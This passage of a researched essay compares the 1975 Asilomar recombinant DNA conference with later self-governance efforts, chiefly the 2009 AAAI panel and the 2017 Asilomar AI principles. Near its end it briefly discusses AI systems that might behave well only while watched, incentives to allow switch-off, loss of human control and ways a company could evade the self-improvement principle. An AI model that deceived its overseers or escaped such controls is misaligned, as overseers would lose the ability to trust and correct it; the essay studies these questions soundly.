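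The later ordinances were only a partial success for public participation. The industry's model ordinance gave the power of approval to local health boards and avoided public hearings, on terms that suited the companies. Companies around Boston found they could use public rules to keep the public at a distance, much as critics of the 1975 conference had feared scientists would do with their own rules.

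### Whether another field can copy the procedure

Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* treats "Asilomar" as a type of process and counts at least two examples, with several other contenders. Treating it this way assumes that what worked in 1975 did not depend on the circumstances of the time. Several admirers of the original conference are unsure of that. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that Berg doubted in 2008 whether such a conference could happen again. Baskin and colleagues, who consider the self-regulation a success, write that nobody has since matched the openness that made it possible.

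Some of those circumstances were unusual. Only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the experiments, according to Clark, so a few dozen people could stop nearly all of them. Most of the American researchers depended on public money. The researchers also had something physical to contain. *Trust in Science* attributes the success of the 1970s ban to a two-step containment strategy, and argues that scientists cannot apply it to editing human embryos. Unlike a weakened bacterium, which a laboratory can contain, an inherited change to a human being is meant to leave the laboratory and be passed on.

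## Meetings that borrowed the model before 2017

In February 2000, twenty-five years after the recombinant DNA conference, Paul Berg, David Baltimore and Maxine Singer returned to Asilomar for a three-day symposium on its legacy. More than 60 invited scientists and scholars attended, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gene Therapy Called Too Risky* (2000). The scientists generally defended scientific self-governance, while other scholars objected that it avoided open public dialogue. Singer argued that the public would have accepted genetically modified foods more readily if agricultural scientists had held a similar conference and agreed on the risks.

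Participants agreed more about money, which gave them a reason to doubt that the procedure would work a second time. Krieger (2000), in *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits*, quotes Donald Fredrickson's complaint that entrepreneurs kept unfavourable results secret by calling them "proprietary". The previous September an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, had died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The head of the institute that developed the therapy had also founded a company that helped to pay for it. Medical centres then reported 691 serious adverse effects in other gene therapy experiments to NIH, 652 of them late. Researchers who hid their failures could not have discussed hazards as the biologists of 1975 did, because that discussion depended on knowing roughly what colleagues were doing. The symposium ended without a formal statement.

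### Geoengineering and gene editing

In March 2010 about 175 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar to discuss geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset global warming. The organisers wanted voluntary guidelines for experiments such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Instead, the meeting produced five broad principles, including that research should serve the collective benefit and that the public should be involved. These were too general for a climate scientist to judge whether a particular experiment should go ahead, which a biologist could do from the 1975 statement. The meeting had a conflict of interest, because the head of the fund that organised it had worked for a company that hoped to sell carbon credits from fertilising the ocean.

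Gene editing brought biologists back to inherited changes in human beings, a subject the 1975 organisers had left off the programme. By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to cut and alter DNA at a chosen place. That January, Berg and Baltimore joined a small meeting in Napa, California, whose participants then published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged any attempt to edit human embryos for clinical use. That May, an essay by one of the four nonscientific participants in 1975, excerpted by Genetic Literacy Project, presented Asilomar as a precedent for international limits on new science, though a hard one to follow.

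In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Baltimore chaired the organising committee, which declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement that it was appropriate.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He Jiankui had met neither of the summit's conditions, but its organisers had no power over him, and the Chinese guidelines that forbade what he did carried no penalties. In 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

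The 1974 moratorium had no enforcement either, but it needed the cooperation of only a few laboratories, whose leaders knew one another. He Jiankui worked largely in secret, and the few foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not make them public. Baltimore called the episode a failure of self-regulation. The Washington statement may well have restrained researchers who cared what their colleagues thought, but it could not restrain someone willing to defy them, and one such person can make a heritable change that nobody can undo.

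### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

No proposed experiment had alarmed AI researchers when they first took up the precedent. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, nearly all AI researchers. The panel's terms of reference covered the possibility of machines matching or surpassing human intelligence and of people losing control of them. They also covered the value of research guidelines and of policies to constrain what autonomous systems could do.

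Horvitz explained his reasons in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He had felt the field would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He thought technologists were replacing religion, with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Unlike the biologists of 1975, Horvitz's panel was responding to alarm that came mostly from outside the field.

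The members discussed the subject by email and telephone for several months before they met at Asilomar. AAAI dates the meeting to 21 and 22 February 2009 in the caption to a photograph of 19 attendees, and Horvitz gives the same dates on his website, in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. The New York Times gives 25 February, but the organisers are the better authority because they were there, while the newspaper was describing a private meeting five months later. In 1975, by contrast, reporters sat through the sessions. Some attendees first discussed the 2009 meeting with other scientists and with journalists in July 2009.

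In August 2009, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, which summarised the work of three subgroups.

The subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control" examined fears and hopes about the distant future, including the "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines might rapidly produce a series of generations, each more intelligent than the last. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later called the resulting change the Singularity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil described it optimistically. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Its members still thought it worthwhile to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected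 outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better and distinguish its possible forms.

A second subgroup dealt with shorter-term challenges. It favoured more research on using AI to protect privacy, on passing control smoothly between people and machines, and on systems that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties. It also discussed computer viruses that criminals or hostile governments might build to learn about their victims over a long period and then act in secret. The chairs knew of no such case, but advised researchers to work on defences before one appeared.

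The subgroup on ethical and legal issues asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something harmful that nobody had foreseen. Such a system might choose a medical treatment or a military target, or advise the people choosing. The subgroup also asked what it would mean for machines to express care or emotion they did not feel. Its members saw value in involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, few of whom were on the panel. The 1975 conference, by contrast, had lawyers on its programme, and their arguments changed the scientists' minds.

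The first subgroup also suggested that researchers tell the public the radical outcomes were unlikely, share the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists", and direct attention towards nearer problems and the benefits of AI. Horvitz and Selman do not give those reasons in any detail. Some panelists wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was, so the panel was proposing to reassure the public before anyone had done that work. The advice was not unreasonable given what AI could do in 2009, and people can fairly call an event unlikely without a full theory of it. But a panel of AI researchers had an obvious interest in calming the public. Horvitz made the worry explicit in a later essay, asking whether premature anxiety might slow or shut down important research.

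The New York Times gave a more dramatic account, describing a group debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. It also reported that some work might take place in a high-security laboratory. The chairs mentioned neither idea in their report, which came out a few weeks later. They proposed no guidelines, and they left the word "Guidelines" out of the name of the first subgroup, which AAAI calls "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines". AAAI's page on the study links to a report from the chairs and a set of slides, but not to the final report that the panel had planned.

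Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that he had arrived at the meeting very optimistic about AI and left wanting to speak out, particularly about how much data companies and others were collecting on people's lives.

### How far the panel followed 1975

Horvitz and Selman said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", though they also wanted the association with 1975. They shared the biologists' broad aim of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and easy to digest as the one on recombinant DNA, but they said "the symbolism stops there".

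The biologists had met during a moratorium, soon after a sudden advance, and needed to decide quickly what to do. AI had no moratorium or comparable breakthrough. Its progress had been "relatively graceful", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs still saw some reasons for attention. Companies were putting AI into larger applications, people were relying more on automation, and software toolkits were about to bring sophisticated methods to developers outside the research community. Yet some panelists felt the urgency came from non-experts, and mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the film due to follow it.

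About five years later, Selman described the panel's Asilomar meeting as "modeled after" the one in 1975 in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*. This fits the earlier statement if he meant the place, the invitations and the sense of responsibility. But it overstates the similarity in procedure, because the AI panel proposed no rules and had no halted research to restart. The chairs' 2009 wording, written within months of the meeting, is more exact.

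Selman also contrasted the two fields. The DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and physical safety measures and a ban on some experiments did much to address them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars and trading systems needed the same kind of autonomy as a drone. In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers did sign an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, as he had thought they might, but the letter was not binding.

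Selman considered it more promising to build safeguards into the systems. Researchers might prove mathematically that a system would stay within certain limits, or have a separate AI module monitor it as it ran. He acknowledged that such a proof would be difficult for a system that had to work in new or unpredictable surroundings. His proposal resembles biological containment, but researchers had not yet invented the safeguards he described, while biologists could already test a weakened bacterium.

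### The panel's judgement of AI's pace

Selman reported in the same slides that a good fraction of AI researchers had abandoned the panel's view of progress within five years, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main cause was that machines were beginning to see and hear. Earlier researchers had designed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply the perception. For example, he said that Stanley, a 2005 robot car associated with panel member Sebastian Thrun, had driven around "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could use other techniques developed over decades.

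The advance came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. Selman traced the core ideas to the mid-1980s. Those ideas had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, which companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu could pay for. He admitted that nobody had predicted this and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The specialists had misjudged their field partly because they judged its future by the methods they were using.

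Selman listed common sense among the "important unknowns". As a test, he asked which object was made of Styrofoam in the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam". Language models now answer such questions routinely. Criminals also use synthetic voices to impersonate people, a danger the panel discussed in 2009, so the panel judged misuse better than it judged how fast AI would progress.

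Its scepticism about an intelligence explosion is harder to assess. None has occurred, but AI companies now use their systems for much of the programming that goes into new ones, and some of their leaders expect the systems to take over more of the research. An informed person can still doubt that this will lead to an intelligence explosion, but it would be hard to describe scientists today as comfortable about it overall.

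The biologists of 1975 had erred in the other direction, but they had planned to revise their rules, which made the error easy to correct. The AI panel had no such plan, though Horvitz later supplied something like one. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the Stanford University project of that name to the panel, whose subjects he thought were too large for a single study. He proposed the project early in 2014, and the university accepted it in June. A standing committee would appoint a new group of experts every five years to assess AI's effects on people and society. His topics included loss of control of AI systems, and he thought further study might either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or suggest ways to make them less likely. He still expected delays in putting useful AI to work to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced.

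### Katja Grace's case study

In July 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a detailed comparison between the 1975 conference and efforts to prepare for advanced AI. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asked how similar the two were, how far the conference had succeeded, and what else those efforts might learn from it. The comparison bore on a common objection that AI safety work was unlikely to succeed because it tried to prevent an unfamiliar danger many years in advance. A past success under similar conditions would weaken that objection.

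Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI, worked from the participants' writings, oral histories and Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 book *Genetic Alchemy*. She interviewed Berg, Baltimore and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who had not been at the conference but had worked in the field since about that time. She also asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell what made AI safety work look unpromising, and drew six features from the conversation.

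| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI safety work in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | New organisms, but familiar responses such as gloves and quarantine | Stranger outcomes, such as government by non-humans, with no obvious policy response |
| Concern among leading scientists | Eminent biologists led the effort, though others opposed it | AI researchers rarely led it |
| Complexity of the prediction | Speculative arguments that crossed several disciplines | Much the same |
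| Value of the precautions if the danger was unreal | Little, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed: some basic research would keep its value, specific containment plans would not |
| Chance to learn from mistakes | Poor, because nobody can easily recall an escaped organism | Poor |
| Time before the expected danger | Almost none | Mostly fifteen years or more |

Grace found the two cases fairly similar in novelty, complexity and the difficulty of learning by trial and error. They differed most in timing. Baltimore told her that participants had not spent much time on dangers five or more years away, because existing experiments kept them busy. Berg remembered discussion of long-term benefits but not of long-term risks. The conference is therefore weak evidence that scientists will act years ahead of a danger, and a better guide to what they do when a danger seems close and they can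 name the experiment that would cause it. The differences in timing and scientific concern have both narrowed since 2015, because prominent AI researchers now warn of dangers they expect within a few years.

MIRI summarised three conclusions but cautioned that nobody had separately vetted them. The immediate dangers that led to the conference turned out to be effectively nonexistent, though experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this. The conference improved general laboratory safety. It also plausibly averted regulation and improved scientists' relations with the public, though Grace did not try to determine whether society benefited from the lack of regulation.

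The evidence for better laboratory safety is the most concrete. Recombinant DNA had attracted biochemists who were used to sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth and had never handled dangerous microbes. Berg remembered that the experienced microbiologists were appalled to see students pour gallons of bacterial culture down the drain. The new rules forced these laboratories to change their habits, which was useful whether or not recombinant organisms were dangerous.

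Grace also doubted that the precautions would have been enough in the worst cases if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. This halves the harm if each escape causes a short illness, but only delays the end by about a month if the first escape destroys civilisation. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. Church and his colleagues later found that strains disabled by the old method could survive by feeding on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*.

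The biologists could have responded to worse news by moving experiments into stricter categories. Grace was less sure that they would have stopped a large part of their field. They wanted to continue their work and avoid outside regulation, and some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science. Berg also noticed that scientists often saw the risks in other people's work but not in their own. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call had started the controversy, admitted that he would probably have found a reason not to worry if he had needed the technique himself.

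Herbert Boyer called the conference "a nightmare", and Stanley Cohen said people with contrary opinions had been afraid to express them. Both men had reasons to resent the restrictions, and several participants did object loudly. Still, a show of hands led by the most powerful people in a field is weak evidence of what everyone in it thinks.

Grace was more encouraging about companies than the speakers at the 2000 symposium were. She concluded that private firms had apparently always followed the NIH Guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities. Berg explained that the communities around their plants would have picketed them if they had been caught ignoring the rules. Her evidence comes mainly from Berg's and Baltimore's memories, and Cetus's hope that Emeryville would not enforce its rules suggests that those memories were generous. Berg's explanation also holds only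 if neighbours know about the danger and can identify the building it might come from.

Neither organiser thought the procedure would suit every field. Berg told Grace that the conference had worked because scientists urgently needed a solution and because ethical, religious and political concerns had not got in the way. Similar attempts over genetically modified foods and embryonic stem cells had failed, he said, because those concerns pushed the scientific questions aside. Singer had been more hopeful about modified foods in 2000. Baltimore agreed that a conference on stem cells would be impossible, but thought one might help decide which studies of dangerous viruses scientists should publish. By this standard, an Asilomar for AI could address how to test a system or keep it within limits, but would be much less suited to deciding whether machines should replace workers.

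Better precedents for early action had other weaknesses. The research project AI Impacts describes another of Grace's 2015 case studies, on the physicist Leo Szilard. By 1934 Szilard had patented the nuclear chain reaction and foreseen its use in explosives, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British War Office to keep the patent secret. He acted years before anyone could build a bomb, but his example shows little about how a whole field might reach agreement.

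Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers six cases, including Asilomar and the efforts of Szilard and other physicists in 1939, and concludes that such self-governance is rare. It seems more likely when the risk is salient, the government looks ready to intervene, the field is small, and both credentialed scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it. Six cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most. The biologists of 1975 met nearly all of them, whereas the AI panel of 2009 had credentialed scientists who thought the main risk was unlikely.

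### The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, held its first conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The conference brought together academic researchers, people from AI companies, and specialists in economics, law and ethics. As at the AAAI meeting, attendance was by invitation and there were no reporters.

Unlike the 2009 panel, the conference was intended to make the safety of advanced AI a respectable subject for research, rather than to reassure the public that such research was unnecessary. An open letter released afterwards called for work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it, including many prominent AI researchers. The accompanying research agenda cited the AAAI panel's interim report and Horvitz's Stanford study. It took up the panel's recommendation, made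 despite its scepticism, to study how to verify the behaviour of complex systems.

Elon Musk backed the letter later that month by pledging 10 million dollars to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial, and in July the institute awarded about 7 million dollars to 37 projects. FLI used its grants to get researchers to take up a neglected subject, not to make them follow rules as NIH did, and it could not restrain anyone who declined the money.

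The Puerto Rico letter contained no limits on research and no call to stop it, so even researchers who thought the danger remote could easily sign. It did not establish what principles the signers would accept for their own work and for the companies that employed them. FLI took up that question at its next conference, which it chose to hold at Asilomar in January 2017.

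## How the 23 AI principles were written in January 2017

FLI held its second AI conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gives the dates as 3 to 8 January, apparently counting a workshop that FLI ran beforehand for the researchers it funded.

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists seven scientific organisers. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel. The others were Peter Norvig of Google, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padua, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the physicist and FLI co-founder Max Tegmark. Elon Musk helped pay for the meeting, along with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and an academic centre for the study of intelligence.

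Attendance was by invitation. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that he tried to decline, saying he knew nothing about AI. The organisers told him they wanted people from diverse fields. He shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a United Nations chemical weapons inspector.

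The organisers gave Friday mainly to economics, most of Saturday to human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and Sunday morning to law, policy and ethics. Alexander joked that they had put superintelligence between safer subjects so that researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said afterwards in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he would have liked more discussion of nearer dangers.

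Conn's page also lists the people in the group photograph and those who missed it. The list has 157 entries, including a question mark for one unidentified person. It omits at least two speakers on the programme, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Rao Kambhampati of AAAI, so attendance was probably about 160. IIIM, an Icelandic institute whose director attended, puts it at 150.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, put attendance at over 1,000, which is far too high. They may have mistaken a count of signatures for a count of guests. They also list Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics of the AI industry, but she is in the photograph. The other critics they name, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are not on FLI's list.

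Many guests worked for the companies building the most advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, who had founded OpenAI with Musk, and Dario Amodei, then a research scientist there. Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Apple and Baidu also had people on the programme. Many university researchers attended, as did a few people from government and campaigning organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch.

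### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute wanted to discover the AI community's "shared vision for AI, should it exist." According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and points they could simplify, and reduced the list to a set of principles.

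In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said he signed the principles because FLI had done "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, such as those from Stanford and the White House. The term is generous, because researchers doing a meta-analysis state their rules for including or excluding studies, while FLI's account includes neither the long list nor the reasons for the cuts.

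Before the conference the organisers surveyed the people they had invited, who suggested improvements and further principles. The organisers revised the list substantially and took the new version to Asilomar. Small groups discussed it and gave detailed comments. They wrote several new principles, improved some of the old ones, and produced competing versions of several principles. FLI then surveyed all the participants on every version of every principle, and kept those that at least 90 per cent supported.

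Alexander described a lunch session where the tables went over the wording. A Harvard philosopher moderated Alexander's table, explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and led the group to an answer that seemed obvious in hindsight. Friends at other tables told Alexander that some people rolled their eyes while others became very emotional. His girlfriend said that other tables "did everything short of come to blows."

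Alexander found this funny because he thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes". People rarely come close to blows over platitudes, so either the participants cared about differences that an outsider could not see, or they were arguing about stronger wording that was later dropped.

FLI has not identified the proposals that didn't make the final list. There must have been some, because the groups wrote rival versions and the list has only one of each. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether anyone proposed a ban, a pause or a duty on particular companies, or how close such a proposal came to passing. The 1975 conference is much better documented on this point, because reporters attended and Fredrickson could later listen to the tapes.

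### How the 90 per cent rule affected the wording

If all 157 people on FLI's list had answered the survey, any 16 of them could have blocked a principle. Those 16 could have been company employees, people who thought superintelligence was a distraction, or people who thought it was the main problem. FLI does not say how many people answered or how it treated those with no opinion.

Drafters who need nine votes in ten have to find and remove the words that lose votes. A deadline, a number or a named company may put off people who accept the general aim, and a qualifier may win them back. Principle 6 calls for proof of safety only "where applicable and feasible", and principle 13 forbids only uses of personal data that "unreasonably" curtail liberty.

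Principle 21 requires people to plan for the risks of AI and reduce them to an extent "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin agreed in general but wanted to know what "commensurate" meant. It could refer to the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do, or the two multiplied together. He worried that multiplying them would give absurd results for a very unlikely catastrophe, such as one with a probability of 0.000001 per cent. For the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that is 75 expected deaths, which would not overwhelm other priorities. The total becomes enormous only if the calculation also includes everyone who might otherwise be born in future. Supporters of principle 21 could disagree about whether to include those people, and therefore about nearly everything the principle requires.

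Weld said the principles were worded so generally that many would still hold if "artificial intelligence" were replaced with "biotechnology", "big data" or "pesticides". The same substitution would not work in the 1975 statement, which specified cabinets, air pressure and weakened bacteria.

The 90 per cent rule cannot be the whole explanation, though. Of the 134 participants in 1975 who were not from the press, no more than about seven are known to have voted against the statement. If most of the others voted for it, it had well over 90 per cent support too. The biologists had stopped their experiments and needed instructions precise enough to restart them. In 2017 nobody had stopped work until the principles were agreed, so participants could drop a disputed detail without holding up their own research.

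FLI also counted support for each principle separately, which is weak evidence of support for the whole list. Suppose a different tenth of the participants had rejected each of ten principles. All ten would have passed, but no one would have agreed with the full set. The actual share who agreed with all 23 was surely much higher, because the same few people probably objected to several principles. People who signed afterwards had to accept or reject all 23 together. Rossi told Conn (2017), in *Francesca Rossi Interview*, that she thought it important to sign "at least the principles that basically everybody unanimously agreed on", but the rule required less agreement than she remembered.

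### The text of the principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides them into three groups.

| Group | Principle | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1. Research Goal | Intelligence that is beneficial, not undirected |
| | 2. Research Funding | Money for work on beneficial use alongside investment in AI |
| | 3. Science-Policy Link | Healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers |
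| | 4. Research Culture | Cooperation, trust and openness among researchers and developers |
| | 5. Race Avoidance | Cooperation between developers so that they do not skimp on safety |
| Ethics and values | 6. Safety | Systems that stay safe and secure for as long as they run |
| | 7. Failure Transparency | A way to find out why a system caused harm |
| | 8. Judicial Transparency | Explanations of AI's part in court decisions that a competent authority can check |
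| | 9. Responsibility | Moral responsibility for designers and builders of advanced AI |
| | 10. Value Alignment | Assurance that highly autonomous systems act on human values |
| | 11. Human Values | Respect for dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| | 12. Personal Privacy | People's control over the data they generate |
| | 13. Liberty and Privacy | No unreasonable loss of liberty through the use of personal data |
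| | 14. Shared Benefit | Benefits for as many people as possible |
| | 15. Shared Prosperity | A broad sharing of the wealth that AI creates |
| | 16. Human Control | Human choice about whether and how to delegate decisions |
| | 17. Non-subversion | Respect for civic processes from those who control advanced AI |
| | 18. AI Arms Race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| Longer-term issues | 19. Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI |
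| | 20. Importance | Care and resources in proportion to a possibly profound change |
| | 21. Risks | Planning in proportion to the risks, above all catastrophic ones |
| | 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict controls on systems that rapidly improve or copy themselves |
| | 23. Common Good | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity |

Few of the principles specify who has to act. Most use "should", and only principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must". Weld complained that principle 18, which calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, had no "operational form". Each side in an arms race can claim that the other is racing while it is only improving its own weapons.

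### Race avoidance and value alignment

Principle 5 is unusual in naming the people it applies to: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Alexander explained the reasoning for such a principle. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish will gain an overwhelming advantage, each will probably skip its safety tests, because testing would let the other win. He concluded that competition within a country called for regulation, while countries competing with each other needed to cooperate.

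The participants adopted the part about cooperation but left out regulation, and they did not specify the safety standards. Refusing all contact with rivals would plainly breach the principle, but a team that cut its testing from six months to six weeks could deny cutting corners, because nobody has set the proper length. Lin thought that developers would first need a cooperative culture, and doubted that they could easily create one. In *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider made a related point about principle 4, calling transparency and cooperation "a nice ideal" that some organisations and governments might not follow.

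The meeting brought together some of the people who would have to cooperate, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, who now lead rival AI companies. Few guests came from outside the United States and Europe, and Alexander wrote that the group lacked comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

Under Principle 10, designers of "highly autonomous" systems should make sure that a system's goals and behaviour will match human values for as long as it operates. The choice of "autonomous" over "intelligent" was sensible, because the danger can depend on what a system is able to do without human approval. Weld pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could not hurt anyone, while a far less intelligent automated system lost the trading firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes.

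The hard part of principle 10 is assuring that an AI system's goals and behaviour will align with human values. Alexander described inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers at the conference considered the most advanced approach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer starts with a goal and rewards the system when it gets closer. In the inverse method, the system observes behaviour and infers a goal that would explain it. It might therefore learn human values by watching people, without anyone having to write the values down. But people often act against their values, and they may not have a consistent set of goals. A system that assumed people's goals were consistent could predict their behaviour very well and still misunderstand their morality.

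A related proposal was to make the system uncertain about what people want. It would then have a reason to let someone switch it off, because that person might understand human values better. Technical researchers at the meeting thought this was possible, but said they would have to redesign reinforcement learning completely.

The researchers could observe how a neural network behaved, but they could not work out why from the strengths of its connections. They therefore could not tell whether a system that behaved well had the right values or behaved well only while people were watching. Nobody could give the assurance that principle 10 requires, so the principle, read strictly, would have ruled out every highly autonomous system based on such networks. Some breaches are easy to recognise, such as a system openly acting against its users' wishes, but it is much harder to show that a system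 complies.

Some signers thought the principle too narrow. Rossi wanted it to cover systems that advise a person, such as a doctor, who makes the final decision, and said designers already had to solve the problem for the machines of 2017. Lin's concern was instead that people have many different values, some of them bad, so a system could match its owner's values exactly and still do great harm.

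### Capability caution

Principle 19 states, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI may be able to do. Participants could not agree on how capable AI would become, so they agreed to acknowledge the uncertainty. This made the principle acceptable to people with opposite expectations, as a 90 per cent approval rule required.

Weld accepted the principle but rejected the reason he thought people had for stating it. "I agree!" he said, because as a scientist he opposed strong or unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle troubled him because he thought it implied that AI might soon surpass people in general and that everyone should worry about that now. He considered that a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill.

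His suspicion has some support in the text. Principle 19 warns against assuming that AI will stop improving at some level, but has no matching warning against assuming that it will soon surpass people. Other signers interpreted the principle in different ways. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared AI safety with cryptography, where specialists plan for the worst case, and thought safety researchers should assume that AI would become as capable as possible. Rossi talked about AI that helped people to think and make decisions, and saw no upper limit to how much it could help.

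The principle doesn't specify who "we" are. Because it concerns what people assume, someone could breach it just by declaring that machines would never match human scientists, though there would be no penalty. The AAAI panel's 2009 advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely would at least have been in tension with it. Horvitz and Selman, who reported that advice, helped to organise the 2017 meeting, so the field's view of what it could responsibly say had clearly changed.

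Weld reacted similarly to principle 21. "How could I disagree?" he asked, since nobody wants to ignore a technology's risks. He endorsed it although he doubted that AI posed a significant risk to humanity's survival. Sceptics could sign the longer-term principles because most of them were conditional in this way. Their signatures show that they thought the subject belonged on the list, but little about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

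### Recursive self-improvement and the common good

Principle 22 comes closest to the 1975 approach because it identifies a dangerous kind of work and requires safeguards for it. Under this principle, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures." Recursive self-improvement is the process behind the intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel had doubted. FLI's grant-holders had not settled the matter either, and their workshop a few days before the vote included a panel on whether self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

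In March 1975, a biologist who wanted to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* could look up the experiment's risk level and the equipment and bacteria it required. For an AI company that wanted a system to design its own successor, principle 22 required only that the controls be strict. It did not specify how quickly a system had to improve before the principle applied, what the controls were or who would inspect them. A company would therefore breach the principle if it had no controls, but could claim to comply with a few weak ones.

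The phrase about systems "designed" for the purpose leaves another gap. A company that used a general-purpose system to program its successor could say that it had designed the system to write software for customers and just happened to use it in its own research. The 1975 statement was harder to evade this way because the required containment depended mainly on where the DNA came from, not on what the researcher meant to do with it.

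Under Principle 23, nobody should develop superintelligence except "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization." Taken literally, this is the most demanding item on the list, since it would forbid companies from building superintelligence mainly for profit and governments from building it for military advantage. Lin thought it might be the most ambitious principle. He expected trouble over whose ethics would count, because everyone believes their own are the best.

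A government that announced a plan to dominate its rivals with superintelligence would clearly breach the principle, but few would be so open. Companies usually say their products benefit everyone, and no state has to admit that it is acting only for itself. The participants did not specify who would judge such claims or what should happen to a project that breached the principle. Both questions would have been much more controversial than the ideal itself.

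### Signatures and the appearance of agreement

By 31 January 2017 more than 1,500 people had signed the principles, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017), whose three founders spoke at the conference. A California resolution supporting the principles was first proposed on 12 June 2023 and is reproduced in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). The resolution lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other signatories, or 5,720 in all. FLI's page showed the same total in April 2026, so either very few people had signed in the meantime or FLI had stopped updating the count.

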